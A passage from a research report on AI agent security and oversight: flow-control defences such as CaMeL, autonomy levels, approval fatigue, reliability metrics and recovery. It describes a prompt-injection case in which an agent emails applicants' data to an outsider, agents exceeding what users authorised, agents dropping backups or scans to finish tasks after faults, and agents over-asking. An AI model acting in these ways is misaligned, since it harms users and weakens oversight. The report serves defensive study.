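Peters-Gill and colleagues compared CaMeL with undefended agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with no data policies switched on. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planning models seem to write plans that cover more of what a task will need. CaMeL also takes more preparation, because engineers must document the exact format of every tool's results before the planning model can write a program to handle them.

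### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction, which did not reach the planning model of either the coordinator or the database agent. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

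Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were again fixed, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without added protection. The structural argument is stronger evidence than the small drop from 0.2% to zero. It shows that adding a bookkeeping agent could reopen a route the firm had closed, even if both agents run CaMeL.

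### Do strict designs block open-ended work?

People use agents partly because agents can act on what they discover. A coding agent may need to read unfamiliar documentation and then do what it recommends, and a research agent has to follow links it didn't know about in advance. A program written beforehand can't include every such step. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks CaMeL failed were ones where the need for another action became clear only after a tool had returned its result.

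Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building narrower agents and accepting some loss of usefulness. They expect that loss to be small for an email and calendar assistant, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger writes.

Other designs allow controlled exceptions, such as endorsement in Randori. With Qwen3.7-plus, endorsement raised Randori's completion of ordinary tasks from 62.5% to 75%, but it also let through the two successful attacks on the GPT-5.2 version. *Flowsh* (2026) extends flow control to agents that run commands on a computer, including coding agents. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them, keeps labels on files from one session to the next, and sends violations to a person for approval.

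Kolluri and colleagues object to how researchers usually measure the usefulness an agent loses under these designs. Benchmarks let an undefended agent act freely, whereas many real products require a person's approval before each serious action. When the team counted only the tasks that agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini could finish without human approval, an ordinary agent completed 24%, FIDES 50%, and their own design, Prudentia, 59%. Prudentia does better because its planning model has access to the policies and can look for a plan that satisfies them.

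This answers the objection only for firms that would otherwise require approval. If a firm lets an undefended assistant pay bills unsupervised, switching to a strict design would add protection, but the assistant would complete fewer tasks. That loss should be small if the assistant only pays known suppliers, since the steps are nearly the same every month. It would be much larger if the owner also expects the assistant to find new suppliers online, negotiate with them and set up their accounts.

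## Deciding when an agent may act alone

Even strict designs such as Flowsh leave some decisions to a person. An autonomy threshold is the point beyond which an agent must ask a person before acting. Published proposals base it on how harmful or irreversible the action is, how confident the agent is, or how much authority the operator has delegated.

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies bases the decision to let an agent act alone mainly on potential harm. It recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval where a mistake could do serious harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement for a coding agent. The agent can read and search without approval. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can undo those edits. An automated reviewer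 checks most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages.

A confidence threshold makes the agent ask when it is unsure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes software that classifies what each tool can do and asks the user when its confidence is below 0.6. This works only if confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the system is right. The threshold also gives little protection against poisoned memory, since the office assistant could be certain that the outsider's account belongs to the supplier.

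How far an agent may act alone depends on what its operator has authorised. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels of authority. An agent may just observe, propose actions, act after approval, act alone within set limits, or act alone within set limits and pass limited authority to other agents. The owner of the small firm might authorise the assistant to pay known suppliers up to $1,000 per invoice.

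The three grounds can lead to different decisions. The owner may have delegated all supplier payments and the assistant may be confident, but a $9,000 transfer to a new account would still be hard to reverse. The six agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. This is a reason not to rely on confidence alone, because the agent supplies the confidence figure itself.

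### Five levels of autonomy

Scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every step.

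The last column of the table shows one way to place the office assistant's work on this scale.

| Level | Person's role | What the person does | Office assistant's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | Suggests wording while the owner writes to an unhappy customer |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | Works through a disputed bill with the owner |
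| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | Compares new suppliers and asks what matters most |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems the agent can't and signs off on consequential actions | Prepares a payment to a new account and waits |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and can switch the agent off | Sorts incoming email into folders |

It is harder to choose a level for paying a known supplier's usual monthly bill. At level 5, the owner might notice a wrong payment only after the money had gone. At level 4, the owner would have to approve each payment, but might stop reading the requests because most would be correct.

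One agent can work at several levels. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* places the product at levels 2 to 4, because the user can take over, the agent can ask for feedback, and it sometimes carries on without an answer. A buyer would therefore learn little about how the agent handles payments from a single level for the whole product. The levels can also be hard to apply. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried them in a pilot survey. Developers found the options slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple five-point scale.

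Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate. To help determine the level, testers would first run the agent without human help, then add more human involvement in each round until its success rate reached a threshold. An agent that reached the threshold without help would count as level 5.

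This test measures how much help the agent needs, which may differ from how much it asks for in use. It also measures success at tasks rather than the harm done by failures. An assistant could pay 99% of invoices correctly without help and send the money for the remaining 1% to a thief. Feng and colleagues leave open the value of *T* and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

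### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the company's API. In Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was steady across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Duration is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

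Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt it. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings required new users to approve each action. The interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

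Claude Code also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through the interface it offers other companies. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, which is probably an overestimate because Claude sometimes saw involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results before release. The same oversight habits could be more dangerous at a firm that uses an agent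 to pay bills.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have defaulted to auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces most requests for approval. Later usage data will therefore reflect this default as well as users' trust.

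How much freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on the person using it than on the task. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. The rest could reflect how each developer treats particular tasks, or measurement error. The sample wasn't representative, but the result suggests that two employees with the same agent could set very different limits on the same work unless their firm sets the limits.

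### Do agents ask when they should?

An agent can err by acting when it should have asked, or by asking when it could safely have continued. A test that counts only the first error would give a perfect score to an agent that asked about everything.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mainly measures the first error, acting without asking. The agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of relevant actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Among critical actions, it asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. The system card doesn't give a rate of unnecessary questions alongside these figures.

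The card gives 92.1% for the o3 version of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, and 90.8% for the version before it. When OpenAI released the o3 version, it reported 94% and 92% for the same two versions. The test or its scoring may have changed. The scores moved by about as much as the gap between the two versions, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

More recent models show that reducing harmful actions can make an agent more likely to stop and ask unnecessarily. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic computer tasks. OpenAI also tells developers that the model is more likely to ask questions and may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

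Anthropic measured both errors for the automated reviewer in auto mode. The reviewer's fast first stage is tuned to block when in doubt, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first has flagged. A blocked agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. The "overeager" actions in the table are real cases where Claude went beyond what an employee had authorised.

| Result | First stage alone | Both stages |
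|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions allowed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data thefts allowed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose ten of an agent's next 10,000 actions are overeager and the rest are ordinary. The first stage alone would block about 850 ordinary actions and allow fewer than one of the ten overeager ones. Both stages together would block about 40 ordinary actions and allow about two overeager ones. Adding the second stage would therefore prevent roughly 800 interruptions but allow about one more overeager action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra action does, which could range from deleting a spare file to emptying a bank account.

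The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat approval of one action as covering a similar one.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. This undermines the assumption that an agent is safe because a person has to approve its actions.

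Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but people also reject a plan to improve it, whereas a command usually needs only a yes or no.

A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

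The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People caught six that it missed, so also requiring a tired person's approval would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

The experiment probably overstates how careless people are with their own work, because the testers were in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic was also comparing its product with the alternative it wanted to replace. Even so, 86% of people accepted a clearly dangerous command, so it is hard to call approval a strong safeguard.

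Yan instead tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. In a second group, a model allowed routine actions and sent the rest to the participant, and the blocking rate was 53.9%.

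The results from that second group show the limits of teaching an agent when to ask. The model referred all seven excessive actions and only three of the 11 required ones to the participants, but they still approved 46% of the excessive actions.

In general, if an agent asks before a share *a* of harmful actions and the person approves a share *h* of those requests, the share that goes ahead is

(1 − *a*) + *a* × *h*

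With OpenAI's 91% for *a* and 46% for *h*, about 51% of harmful actions would go ahead. Asking every time would reduce this only to 46%. The two figures come from different tests, so the result only illustrates why a high confirmation rate doesn't guarantee a low rate of harm.

Some of these approvals may have reflected real preferences. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Yan counted both as failures because neither was part of the task.

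People did much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, possibly because Yan's prompts described each action and its consequences in plain language and covered only 18 actions. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause. The 2026 paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also identifies unclear prompts as a problem. It examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, and in 80, users had switched on automatic approval.

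Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not significantly more careful when approving actions. Both findings rely on self-reports. Heavy users may also hear of more incidents, although the first difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

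One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often, with each request covering a larger decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which the user approves a plan instead of each step. The owner of the small firm might approve a weekly list of payments showing each supplier, amount and any change of account. The list should be easier to check than a stream of separate requests, but the owner would still need to check any changed account against a source other than the assistant's notes.

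Standing rules are another remedy. In Yan's third group, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. This group saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. Setting the rules may have made people feel safer than they were, though the study didn't test that explanation.

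### Fixed limits or limits that loosen

A fixed limit requires approval for certain actions no matter how well the agent has behaved. Its main advantage is that an attacker can't weaken it by building trust over time. If the office assistant could pay larger sums without approval to any account with a good history, a thief could send several small, genuine-looking bills before a large one.

A good record, like a clean run of tests, is weak evidence about rare failures. After 300 correct payments, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. An update to the underlying model can also make the old record irrelevant.

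Past approvals are also a poor basis for loosening limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. The practitioners' permission decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The paper advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from a tired owner's approvals would ask for permission less often when the owner was already too inattentive.

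This fatigue is also a reason to loosen limits. A limit set for an agent's first week may produce hundreds of unnecessary prompts a year later, and people who have stopped reading prompts will miss the important one. Anthropic argues against laws that require approval of every action because it expects them to add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That correlation doesn't show that fewer interventions caused better results. Anthropic also benefits commercially when agents run for longer.

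The two approaches can work together. The six agencies recommend increasing an agent's autonomy gradually and withdrawing it after failures, but they also want human approval before any high-impact action. Auto mode similarly lets most work proceed but withholds approval for some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. The owner could therefore let the assistant file documents or answer routine questions alone once it had proved reliable, while continuing to approve every new bank account.

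The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, the small firm shouldn't let its assistant make payments at all. That would prevent the loss but also remove much of the reason for having the assistant.

### No validated number

Nobody has validated a numerical autonomy threshold for general use. The closest is Yan's confidence cut-off of 0.6, which was tested in a simulation. When classifications below the cut-off were sent to the user, the share of tools that could run without review but should have been blocked fell from 14% to 11%, while unnecessary prompts rose from 4% to 7%. Yan compared this cut-off only with having none, so the results don't show whether 0.6 is better than 0.5 or 0.8. Only three of 120 tools fell below the cut-off, and the software made other mistakes with high confidence.

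Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic tested the reviewer as a whole and offers no evidence for choosing these limits over others.

To validate a threshold, researchers would need to test several values on the same tasks, count both kinds of error, and observe how people respond when the agent asks for approval. They would also need to test it against attackers who know the threshold, since a thief who knows that payments under $1,000 need no approval will request $999.

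## Measuring how agents withstand and recover from failure

Approval limits won't prevent every loss, so the owner of the small firm also needs to know how the office assistant behaves when something goes wrong. Reliability means behaving consistently under ordinary variation, such as a supplier wording this month's reminder differently. Resilience also covers attacks, serious failures and recovery. An assistant could pay every bill correctly for a year and still be unable to recover from one false account number in its notes. So far, researchers have measured reliability much more thoroughly than recovery.

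### Twelve measures of reliability

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Two assistants might each complete 80% of their tasks, but one always fails at the same 20% while the other fails at random. The owner could avoid giving the first assistant the tasks it can't do, but would have to check everything the second did.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) presents twelve measures to capture such differences. The measures are sorted into four groups taken from engineering practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill.

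| Group | What the measures cover | How the testers obtain them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Success despite tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Repeat the tasks under each kind of change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines the two | Ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded |
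| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | Have a language model read the record of each run |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions used require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Such errors distort the results by making an agent look overconfident when its correct answer is marked wrong.

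### Three of the formulas

For outcome consistency, let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

The measure scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes it. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, because the measure is meant to separate steadiness from skill. A task completed in half of runs scores 0, and one completed in 80% scores 0.36. An agent that always completes 60% of its tasks and never completes the rest therefore scores 1 overall, while an agent with a 60% chance of completing each task scores 0.04.

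Five runs are too few to measure consistency accurately, and the resulting score tends to be too high. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will succeed in all five runs about a third of the time and get a perfect score. Its average score over many such tests would be about 0.49 instead of the true 0.36, so even the low consistency the study found is probably an overestimate.

Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without deliberately caused faults:

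accuracy under faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% under faults scores 0.9, as does one that drops from 40% to 36%. Scores are capped at 1, even if an agent happens to do better under faults.

The safety score is

1 − (chance of a violation × mean severity of violations)

where severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks with a mean severity of 0.5, it scores 0.95.

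Rabanser and colleagues average the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but leave safety out because the worst violations are rare and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of these three and causes a disaster in 1% of tasks. Its safety score would be 0.99, and including it would raise the average from 0.80 to about 0.85. The researchers instead treat safety as a limit that an agent must meet whatever its other scores.

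Reporting safety separately solves only part of the problem. An agent that makes minor slips in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as the one that causes disasters. The paper cites Kaplan and Garrick for its formula, which multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity, although they advised against keeping only the product. A buyer should look at frequency and severity separately, and the paper reports both.

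### More accurate but only slightly more reliable

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again, even with random word choice turned off in the models that allow this. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

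The team reworded each request to include the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce. Most leading models coped well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. A misread request does less damage when the agent has only a few possible actions, as when changing a booking, than when it leads the agent to run the wrong web search.

Safety improved more clearly, with far fewer violations among recent models. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is what the owner of an office assistant would worry about most.

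Overall reliability rose only slightly, partly because of how the team built the score. Most models already scored near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so that part of the average had little room to rise. Two of the four consistency measures concern the kinds and order of actions, which an owner might not care about if the agent pays the bills. The evidence of slow progress is therefore stronger for outcome consistency than for the overall score. The study also used only one agent design per benchmark and doesn't cover models released since May 2026.

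One objection is that models will become reliable without separate effort as they improve, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but reply that agents are still far from it on realistic tasks. They add that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but would be unacceptable working alone.

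### Seven kinds of fault

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how a system copes. The Princeton team gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, drawn from seven types.

| Fault | Share of injected faults |
|---|---|
| The tool takes too long to answer | 30% |
| The server reports an internal error | 25% |
| The service refuses because of too many requests | 20% |
| The network connection fails | 15% |
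| Part of the answer is missing | 5% |
| The answer is garbled | 3% |
| The answer is empty | 2% |

Most models scored close to 1 for fault robustness, but the test may have been milder than it looks. In the published outline of the code, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working, so all three fail 10.5% of the time. If the experiment followed this outline, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent (20% × 10.5%). An agent that made ten calls would have had about a one-in-five chance of seeing at least one error.

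The mix of faults also favours those that are easy to notice. After a timeout, the agent can tell that something went wrong, but an invoice list with two entries missing may look complete. Only 5% of the injected faults were of that kind.

More importantly, the study excludes deliberate attacks. Its faults occur at random and its rewordings are benign, whereas an attacker chooses which service to disrupt and when. A high robustness score is therefore not evidence that the office assistant would resist a hostile email.

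### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

If a well-calibrated office assistant says it is 90% sure about each of 100 payments, about 90 should be correct. The calibration score is one minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, so an assistant that always says it is 90% sure but is right 55% of the time would score 0.65.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude. Models were better calibrated on GAIA than on τ-bench, where every model was overconfident. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

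An agent's confidence scores help a person decide which actions to check only if the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. This property is called discrimination, and good calibration doesn't guarantee it. An assistant that reported 90% confidence in every payment and got 90% right would be perfectly calibrated, but its owner couldn't tell which payments to check. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

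Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but it started very low, and most models' confidence scores were still no better than chance at identifying failures. On GAIA, the confidence scores were more informative, but discrimination did not noticeably improve over time and worsened in some of the newest models.

These results weaken the case for letting an agent use its own confidence to decide when to ask for approval. The study also recorded the agent's confidence after it had finished, but the owner needs a warning before the money is sent.

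### Rewording and faults together

The Princeton team tested each kind of disturbance separately. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined them, running 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping while varying the amount of rewording and the rate of faults. The main measure was the share of tasks that the agent completed on both of two attempts. Unlike outcome consistency, this measure reflects both skill and steadiness, because an agent that always fails scores zero.

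The test used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are long out of date, so its figures are mainly illustrative. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% under ideal conditions to 84.0% with both rewording and faults. Testing either disturbance alone would have missed part of that decline. Gupta also writes that single-run tests overestimate reliability by 20–40%, but the largest declines in the reported results are about 13 percentage points.

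ReliabilityBench also counts how often agents recover from a fault. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while a more elaborate one that also reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler designs cope better, but a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

The same caution applies to the finding that rate limits, where a service refuses further requests for a while, do the most harm. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts, a difference of four runs. The reported behaviour is still informative, since some agents gave up when they could have waited and tried again.

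### Choosing the right repair

Retrying is the right response to a timeout, but it won't correct an out-of-date price list. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, built a controller that classifies a failure before choosing a remedy, such as correcting a tool's inputs or fetching fresh information. They compared it with simple retrying and full replanning on 100 tasks with injected faults.

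When each method had only one recovery attempt, the controller completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 88.2% for replanning and 85.3% for retrying. The test suited the controller because the faults belonged to the broad classes it was built to recognise, and an unfamiliar failure would be harder to classify.

Babu and Agrawal define two measures that other testers could use. The recovery success rate is the number of failures repaired divided by the number detected. The silent failure rate is the share of completed outputs that are wrong in ways the system didn't detect. Testers need both, because undetected failures don't count against the recovery success rate. If an assistant has 100 failures, detects 50 and repairs 45, its recovery success rate is 90%, although 55 failures remain.

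### Rollback after the damage is done

Some failures become apparent only after the task is over. The usual remedy is to roll back the agent, or the systems it changed, to an earlier saved state. In their survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues found only 27 that provide any form of rollback. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeds after stored information has been corrupted, what resources it requires, how long it takes, or how much good information it loses. Ding and colleagues don't claim that their survey is complete, and some tests of poisoned memory, such as *MemSecBench*, do measure how much hostile and legitimate content remains after a clean-up.

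Ding and colleagues separate three tasks that people call rollback: restoring what the agent has stored, reversing the steps of a half-finished job, and undoing effects in the outside world, such as a payment. The 27 works include all three, but undoing outside effects is the rarest.

The survey also names two early attempts at measurement. MEMPROBE tests whether an agent's memory can be recovered, which proved to be a separate ability from completing tasks. MTTR-A measures how long a group of agents takes to notice and correct reasoning that has drifted off course.

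### How long, and how much lost?

Organisations that run ordinary computer systems usually set two targets for recovery. A recovery-time objective is the longest acceptable delay between a failure and the return of normal service. A recovery-point objective is the largest acceptable loss of recent data, measured in time. A firm that can tolerate losing one day's records needs to save a copy at least once a day.

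Recovery-time and recovery-point objectives are harder to apply to an agent with poisoned memory. Suppose a thief's account number enters the office assistant's notes on 1 March and the owner notices on 22 March. Staff have the assistant running again within two hours, which meets a four-hour recovery-time objective. But every nightly copy since 1 March contains the false entry, so restoring a clean one means losing three weeks of notes. That loss misses a one-day recovery-point objective, which the nightly copies would have met after a disk failure.

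The loss depends mainly on how long the false entry went unnoticed, so a recovery test should measure that delay as well as the repair time. If staff can identify the bad entries, removing only those could save most of the legitimate notes. Neither target covers money already sent to the thief, so a test should also report which outside effects remain after the assistant is working again.

### Protections lost on the way around a fault

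An agent that recovers can still do harm if it skips a safeguard to finish the job. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models on tasks that require a protective step. Agents had to back up files before changing them, scan documents before uploading them, or check access rights before querying a database.

When the researchers made the protective service fail, agents completed a sensitive action without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), compared with 9 of 247 runs (3.6%) when faults were random. This is partly because random faults hit the protective service less often. But an attacker able to disrupt a service would choose that one, and wouldn't need to give the agent any instructions.

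In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task. A fault robustness test that measured only task completion would have counted those runs as successes.

DeepSeek Flash kept the required protection in all 36 runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped it after a fault, but had skipped it from the start in 25 of 36 runs. A tester who counted only protections lost after a fault would have rated the two models equally. Across all the models, about a third of runs lacked the protection even when nothing had failed.

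Clearer error messages didn't reliably help. In a second experiment with 1,296 runs, agents went ahead in 68 after a trustworthy check had shown that the protection was missing.

Ma and colleagues then moved the decision from the model to their software, ARGUS, which checks that the required protection is in place immediately before each sensitive action, regardless of the agent's earlier steps. They recorded no lost protections in 576 runs with these checks, compared with 97 in 288 runs without them. As with CaMeL, the guarantee covers only actions that pass through the software.

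Blocking unsafe actions can leave legitimate work unfinished. In tests where a protective service failed, DeepSeek Flash safely completed 28 of 36 tasks when the software only blocked unsafe actions. When the software also pointed it to a safe alternative, it completed all 35 runs that ended normally. If the bank's account-checking service is down, the office assistant should likewise verify a new account in another approved way, or wait.

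### When a correct rollback is unsafe

Rollback can weaken security even when it works as designed. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a saved state rarely includes everything the agent's later decisions depend on. The paper describes five resulting problems and looks for them in 1,735 runs on five systems. The office assistant examples in the table are hypothetical.

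| Problem | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The saved state leaves out something the agent needs | An old invoice file comes back, but the note that a newer version passed its checks remains | 67.2% |
| Saved parts come from different moments | The task list dates from after a correction and the supplier list from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The restored notes list an account that the supplier has since closed | 11.4% |
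| The agent decides differently the second time | It approves an invoice that it had rejected | 67.7% |
| The agent forgets an effect that remains | It has paid a bill, loses the record and pays again | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted a difference as relevant to security if it could change the outcome of the task, so their percentages would include many errors that no attacker could use. They built attacks from 30 of the confirmed cases, and all 30 succeeded, but those attacks assumed that the agent was already using a malicious skill file.

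The low figure for forgotten effects is also misleading for a firm that makes payments, because few of the benchmark tasks did anything lasting outside the test environment. In a separate test of 96 jobs involving payments, messages or changes to online resources, the researchers interrupted the agent after it took an action but before it recorded it. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases. Recording the action before taking it was no better, because in 93 cases the restored agent treated an action as done when it wasn't.

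Saving more of the system solves only some of these problems. E2B, which saves the files and working memory of a whole virtual machine, avoided the first two but still had the others, because restoring a machine doesn't restore the bank's records. Giving each payment a unique number protects better against double payment, since the bank can then recognise and refuse a repeat. Wu and colleagues recommend this kind of coordination with outside services for any action with lasting effects.

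### Attacks that exploit repeated recovery

Every retry costs money because the model processes more text. In a resource-exhaustion attack, an outsider sends an agent bloated documents or repeated error messages to make it use far more computing than the task requires. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such attacks raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The agent may still finish its task, so the owner might not notice the attack until the bill arrives.

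Unlimited retries help the attacker, but stopping at the first error wastes work the agent has already done correctly. Chen and colleagues propose a limit between the two. Trusted software outside the agent divides the task into parts and gives each part a token budget that retries can't renew. If a part uses up its budget or keeps failing, the agent can draw on a shared recovery budget, which is also fixed and can't be reset. The software checks with the business system that a part is complete, instead of relying on the agent's report.

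In a simple version of this scheme, the office assistant might have 10,000 tokens for each of five invoices and 15,000 for recovery. It could then use at most 65,000 tokens on the job, however many errors an attacker caused.

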